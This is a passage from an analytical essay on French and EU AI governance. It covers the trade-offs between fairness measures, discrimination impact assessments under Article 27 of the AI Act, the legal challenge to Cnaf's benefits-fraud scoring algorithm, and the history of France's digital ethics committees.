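The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the two measures conflict. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The false positive rate (FPR), ProPublica's main concern, is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend. The four quantities are tied together:

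FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

A score might be used to predict reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV and TPR of 0.6 in both. This means that 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and that it flags 60% of those who reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of about 17%. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the PPV and TPR are the same in both.

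A better algorithm cannot remove the conflict while the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect. If the developers set the first group's false positive rate at 17% and keep the positive predictive value at 0.6, the score will identify only about 26% of that group's reoffenders.

False positives matter when the consequence is prison, but their rate can mislead. If the police arrested another 500 harmless people from the first group and the score flagged none of them, the false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%, although the 200 people already wrongly flagged would be no better off. Northpointe's measure has a different flaw, which is that it relies on records of arrests and charges. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, a score can predict those records accurately while exaggerating how often black people commit crimes.

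A discrimination impact assessment that reported only whether a system was "fair" would therefore provide very little information. A more useful assessment would report several measures of fairness, explain which one the system's makers prioritized, and identify who is disadvantaged by that choice.

### Box-ticking and Article 27

The obvious objection to a discrimination impact assessment (DIA) is that companies would be assessing themselves. A company could report whichever of the several measures suits it, complete the rest of the assessment as a formality and continue as before. Free software might make this easier by supplying standard answers.

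Later checks partly answer this objection, because they make a false or empty assessment risky for its author. If the recruitment site had predicted equal invitation rates and auditors then found 30% and 24%, it would have to explain the difference. Regulators could also set the measures in advance, so that companies could not choose them after seeing the results. Discrimination impact assessments are therefore worth having mainly where audits are likely, and Villani was right to propose the two together.

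The EU has since adopted a requirement similar to the DIA. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to most public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

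Villani wanted the makers of AI systems to carry out the assessment, whereas Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires it of users. A bank knows its customers but may know little about how a supplier trained its scoring system, although it can rely on the supplier's own assessments. Article 27 is also broader, covering rights such as privacy as well as equality, but it does not require error rates for each group. It generally does not apply to private companies that use AI only for their own recruitment, which was Villani's example. Makers of high-risk systems must separately examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, which is closer to his proposal.

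Like the other high-risk duties that the EU postponed in 2026, Article 27 should apply from December 2027.

### The family benefits algorithm

France's most important test case concerns Cnaf, the national family benefits fund, which pays 13.8 million households. Cnaf uses an algorithm to score households by the risk that it has overpaid them, and inspectors use the scores to help decide whom to check. In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more joined them in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group and one of the claimants, says in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that having a low income, being unemployed and receiving disability benefits all raise a person's score.

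Cnaf plays down the algorithm's role in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), saying that it selected fewer than 1% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024. But most of those checks were automatic comparisons of data. The algorithm selected 6.5%, or roughly 160,000, of the 2.5 million checks in which inspectors asked for documents or met people.

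The claimants also argue, in a brief La Quadrature du Net submitted to the court, that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination based on sex. Most single parents are women, so this looks more like a classic case of indirect discrimination. The claimants have an incentive to call it direct because Cnaf would then find it much harder to justify.

If the court treats the discrimination as indirect, Cnaf can point to the legitimate aim of paying people the right amount, but it would still have to show that scoring is necessary. Members of its own ethics group discussed this in November 2025. According to the minutes (Cnaf, 2025), the Council of Europe had been urging governments since 2017 to abandon such targeting. That would mean choosing people at random or, at the least, justifying the targeting very rigorously. Random checks would also supply evidence for such a justification.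 Suppose 1,000 random checks found 100 large overpayments and 1,000 targeted checks found 400. Targeting would clearly work, but if 1,000 checks chosen by a model that ignored income found 350, it would be hard to argue that Cnaf needed to use income.

In January 2026 Cnaf introduced a new model and published its source code. The model uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method in which each factor has a visible weight, to estimate the risk of an overpayment of more than €600 over six months. Cnaf left out nationality, gender and address but kept income, which it calls unavoidable. Leaving out gender does not prevent indirect discrimination, since other factors may affect women and men differently. The model also uses whether a guardian manages the household's file, which may partly stand in for disability.

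Anyone can now calculate how the model would score an invented household, but finding out how scores are distributed across real families requires Cnaf's data. The Facebook auditors, by contrast, could see the results but not the code.

Cnaf's statisticians, who had the data, produced an internal study of both the old and new models in 2025. Because they examined the new model before it came into use, the study was close to a discrimination impact assessment (DIA). La Quadrature du Net says the statisticians acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects in the study. The claimants obtained it and submitted it to the court in December 2025. By their account, the Defender of Rights had also confirmed the discrimination two months earlier. A self-assessment can therefore be more than a formality, but the case may lead other organisations to put less in writing.

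The new code does not settle the dispute over the old 2018 model, which Cnaf was using when it made the decision that the claimants are challenging. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that it had asked for that version on 28 January and had not yet received a reply. The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled since. In April 2026 Cnaf still presented the new algorithm as its tool for targeting checks.

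## Ethics teaching for engineers and a national ethics committee

Audits and impact assessments work best where the law already forbids something. Villani also worried about choices that the law leaves open. He asked, for example, whether recruiters should pick the best candidate on diplomas alone. A program that ranked applicants this way could be legal and still shut out people who had learned the job without a degree. For such choices he relied on the judgement of the engineers who build the systems and of a national committee.

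### Ethics in engineering courses

According to Villani, engineering schools and university computing courses taught almost no ethics. He wanted students to learn the concepts they would need to recognise a moral problem at work, then practise on concrete cases. He did not want courses to impose a moral doctrine or drill students in the law and company rules, since he expected computer specialists to obey the law anyway. He argued that developers bear more responsibility where rules are missing or inadequate.

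Villani proposed adding ethics and the social sciences to every engineering and computer science course. A student might major in computing and minor in law. Law students could do the reverse, because he thought lawyers should share the work of keeping AI systems legal.

The Commission des titres d'ingénieur, which accredits French engineering degrees, already listed ethics and responsibility among the skills of a graduate engineer when Villani wrote his report, and it still does. If he was right about the courses, engineering schools can teach very little ethics even when the accreditation rules include it.

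There is not much evidence that teaching changes what developers do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios containing an ethical problem. Telling participants to consider the code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had no observable effect on their answers. A code is much less than a course, so this is stronger evidence against charters than against teaching. In *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses*, Horton and colleagues (2022) found that short ethics modules at the University of Toronto increased students' interest in the subject and their confidence in handling it. Neither study followed people into their jobs, so Villani's hope that responsible graduates would build more responsible technology remains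 largely untested.

### The committee Villani proposed

Villani wanted a national advisory committee on the ethics of digital technology and AI to consider questions too large for one developer. His model was the CCNE, the national consultative ethics committee for health and life sciences, which France created in 1983, the year after the birth of its first test-tube baby. The two committees would be separate but could give joint opinions where their fields overlapped, for instance on biohacking or health data.

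The president, ministers, the heads of both chambers of parliament, universities and public bodies could refer questions to the new committee. It could also choose its own subjects, and Villani was open to letting the public refer questions too.

Villani wanted the national ethics committee to guide researchers and companies, as a German commission had recently done for driverless cars. That commission held that a car in an unavoidable accident must not choose its victims by age or sex, a rule precise enough for a programmer to follow. The French committee would also advise the state on its own choices, such as its use of AI for surveillance and its position on autonomous weapons.

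Villani emphasised involving people outside government. The committee could include members from civil society and run consultations and opinion polls. It could also copy the CCNE, which asks a representative sample of citizens for their views before Parliament revises the bioethics laws. It could map the ethics charters that companies, unions and associations were writing, and perhaps certify them. Certification fits badly with the rest of the plan, because companies would advertise the certificate and a committee that had vouched for a company's charter would find it awkward to criticise that company's products.

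### The pilot committee, 2019–2024

In July 2019 Prime Minister Philippe asked the CCNE to set up a pilot committee for digital ethics, the CNPEN. It first met on 4 December, with Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist from Inria, as director. According to *L'éthique numérique*, an introduction to digital ethics published by Ellipses, the committee had 26 other members, all volunteers, including five from the CCNE. The pilot was meant to last two years but ran for more than four.

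The CNPEN issued nine opinions, two of them with the CCNE. Their subjects included driverless vehicles, the metaverse, and whether a researcher's change of name should apply to papers already published online.

In February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, the digital minister asked the committee for an opinion on generative AI, and it replied by the end of June. It recommended, among other things, that developers watermark machine-written text so people can tell it from human writing, and assess the environmental impact of their systems. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, but EU negotiators were already working on transparency rules, and there is no clear sign that the French opinion influenced them.

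The joint opinion on AI in medical diagnosis dates from November 2022, according to the CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024*. The two committees wanted hospitals to use AI primarily to improve care, and only secondarily to save money or simplify management. They also called for human control of the diagnosis at every stage and for ways of reaching a diagnosis without AI. The last recommendation makes human control more credible, because doctors who no longer practise diagnosing unaided will struggle to notice the machine's mistakes. Doctors may also find it easier to follow the machine than to overrule it, like the judge given a score in Villani's example.

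It is hard to find a decision that any of the nine opinions changed. In May 2023, Parliament authorised a trial of video analysis software for the Paris Olympics, to detect events such as crowd surges. Surveillance was one of the subjects Villani had singled out, but the CNPEN published its opinion on facial and behavioural recognition only after that vote. It gave no opinion on autonomous weapons, which the armed forces ministry's own ethics committee had dealt with in 2021.

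The best example of influence predates the pilot. In 2018 the CCNE proposed writing into law a "human guarantee", or human supervision, for digital tools in health care. The 2021 bioethics law adopted part of the idea. It requires doctors who use a machine-learning tool to make sure the patient knows, and the tool's designers to make sure users can understand how it works.

The CCNE had an advantage over the CNPEN because Parliament revises the bioethics laws every few years but has no such schedule for digital technology. Since 2011, the CCNE has had to organise a public debate before each bioethics reform, so its advice reaches legislators when they are about to vote on the subject. The CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), its report on the latest debate, treats the committee and the bioethics laws as inseparable parts of one system.

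### The permanent committee

A decree of 23 May 2024 replaced the pilot with a permanent body, the CCNEN, which has a president and 20 members. They serve three-year terms, renewable once. Most of the seats stayed empty for more than 15 months. Kirchner became president in February 2025, and Prime Minister François Bayrou appointed most of the other members on 4 September.

Ministers proposed seven of the 20 members, research and higher education bodies proposed six, and the two highest courts named one each. The CCNE, the CNIL and the French Digital Council each proposed one, according to the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2025).

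That leaves two seats for civil society. One went to a judge and the other to the public affairs director of a mutual insurer for hospital staff, according to the biographies in the CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025). None of the 20 members is there as an employee of a big AI company, so the committee has the distance from commercial interests that Villani wanted. But it also has no one from a digital rights group and no ordinary citizens. Its members are experts, most of whom work for the state or publicly funded institutions.

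The CCNEN's referral rules closely follow the Villani report. Much the same authorities can refer questions to it, and it can choose its own subjects. It can also take up a question from any member of the public, according to Ellipses' book.

The decree follows Villani's ideas about public debate less closely. Kirchner (2025) quotes its first article in *Libertés de penser et de s'exprimer*, a talk to the ethics committee of the medical research institute Inserm. The article gives the CCNEN the job of organising debates and workshops, "notably" for public authorities, whereas Villani intended them for citizens. It also covers recommendations to public authorities and exchanges with similar bodies abroad, but contains nothing about certifying charters.

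Accounts differ on how separate the CCNEN is from the CCNE, partly because the two share offices and a press service. The article Kirchner quotes places the CCNEN under the prime minister's office, not the CCNE, and says it works "in full independence". The CCNE handles the CCNEN's administration and finances and proposes one of its members, but has no authority over its opinions, so on paper the two are separate in the way Villani asked for.

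The CCNEN's independence from the government is less secure. The prime minister appoints most of the members, and a later prime minister could abolish the committee by decree, without a vote in Parliament. The CCNE is better protected because the Public Health Code sets out its mission, but it too was created by decree, according to AP-HP's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2002), a legal note from the Paris public hospitals. Parliament could give the CCNEN the same protection.

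The new committee's first press release, the CCNEN's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), called France the first nation with a national committee of this kind. The CCNE (2024) repeated the claim in its own press release. The claim is doubtful because Denmark's government set up a Data Ethics Council, whose work covers AI, in 2019, months before the French pilot first met. France was first only if a data ethics committee does not count as a digital ethics committee. Villani had also written in 2018 that the United Kingdom had already announced a national ethics committee.

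The CCNEN published its first opinion, written jointly with the CCNE, on 7 April 2026, just over eight years after Villani's report. The opinion, *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), covers brain-computer interfaces and other devices that record or alter nervous system activity. It recommends banning invasive devices except for medical purposes and treating neural data as sensitive personal data under the GDPR. An employer, for instance, should not be able to use brain recordings to discriminate between workers.

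The CCNEN had inherited much of this work. Girault (2025) describes it in *Neurotechnologies* as a collaboration that began with the CNPEN, with 20 hearings and a target date of late 2025. The two committees also asked for a place on the agenda of the 2026 bioethics debate and in the next revision of the law. This gives the opinion a better chance of having some effect than most of the CNPEN's had, but that chance depends on the CCNE's route to Parliament. The CCNEN does not appear to have published another opinion by early December 2026.

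### Overlapping bodies and advice without power

Like the CCNEN, several other public bodies work on digital ethics. The CNIL still has the digital ethics mission that Parliament gave it in 2016, and cited that mission when it announced a public debate on persuasion and elections for 16 November 2026 (CNIL's *Évènement air 2026 : Convaincre ou manipuler ?* (2026)). In June, the national human rights commission (CNCDH) adopted an opinion on the design of digital services, *Avis pour une conception des services numériques respectueuse des droits humains* (2026). The education ministry has its own digital ethics committee, which was preparing a guide to the good use of AI, according to CEDUNE's *Les travaux en cours 2026* (2026).

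The most awkward overlap is with the Council for AI and Digital Technology, which in 2025 replaced the French Digital Council, where four of Villani's team had worked. According to DITP, the government's office for public service reform, the new council's tasks include advising ministers, informing public debate and issuing independent opinions.

On 20 February 2026 the digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique to form a commission on generative AI and human vulnerability. She did not give the question to the CCNEN, although the subject suited it very well and its members had been in place for five months. The council's *Protéger sans empêcher* shows that two CCNEN members, Serena Villata and Célia Zolynski, joined the commission, with Villata as one of its three chairs, so the minister evidently had no objection to the CCNEN's experts.

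After 55 hearings, the commission made 18 recommendations. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reports that the commission wants a risk assessment before any generative AI system goes on sale to the public, and strict limits on systems that flatter users or seem too human. The CNPEN had already addressed some of this in 2021, when it advised chatbot designers to discourage people from attributing moral qualities to the machine. A temporary commission can give all its time to one subject, and this one reported within nine months, but the CNPEN had taken about four months to answer the minister's question about generative AI.

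Some overlap between advisory bodies is harmless, and even useful. A regulator, a human rights commission and an ethics committee look for different things in the same chatbot, and if they agree, their advice carries more weight. But a minister with several advisers can pick the one most likely to give a convenient answer, or commission a new report instead of acting on the last one.

There are good reasons to keep the committee advisory, even though that makes it easy to ignore. Villani wanted society to decide democratically which forms of AI are appropriate, and giving 21 appointees binding powers would take that decision away from elected representatives. Companies would also have far more reason to lobby the appointees.

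An advisory committee can also take up questions before anyone brings them to court. In 2021 the CNPEN considered chatbots that imitate a dead person using the messages they left behind. Such a chatbot might comfort a widow, or it might keep her from accepting her husband's death. The GDPR does not protect the data of the dead. The CNPEN recommended technical limits on these chatbots and a wide public discussion before any legislation. That seems reasonable when nobody yet knows how people will react to them.

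Advice can have some force without being binding. Villani never proposed that ministers should have to answer the committee's opinions. A duty to reply in writing within, say, six months would leave the decision with the government but oblige it to give reasons for rejecting the advice. The replies would also show which opinions had made a difference, which is almost impossible to establish for the CNPEN's nine opinions.
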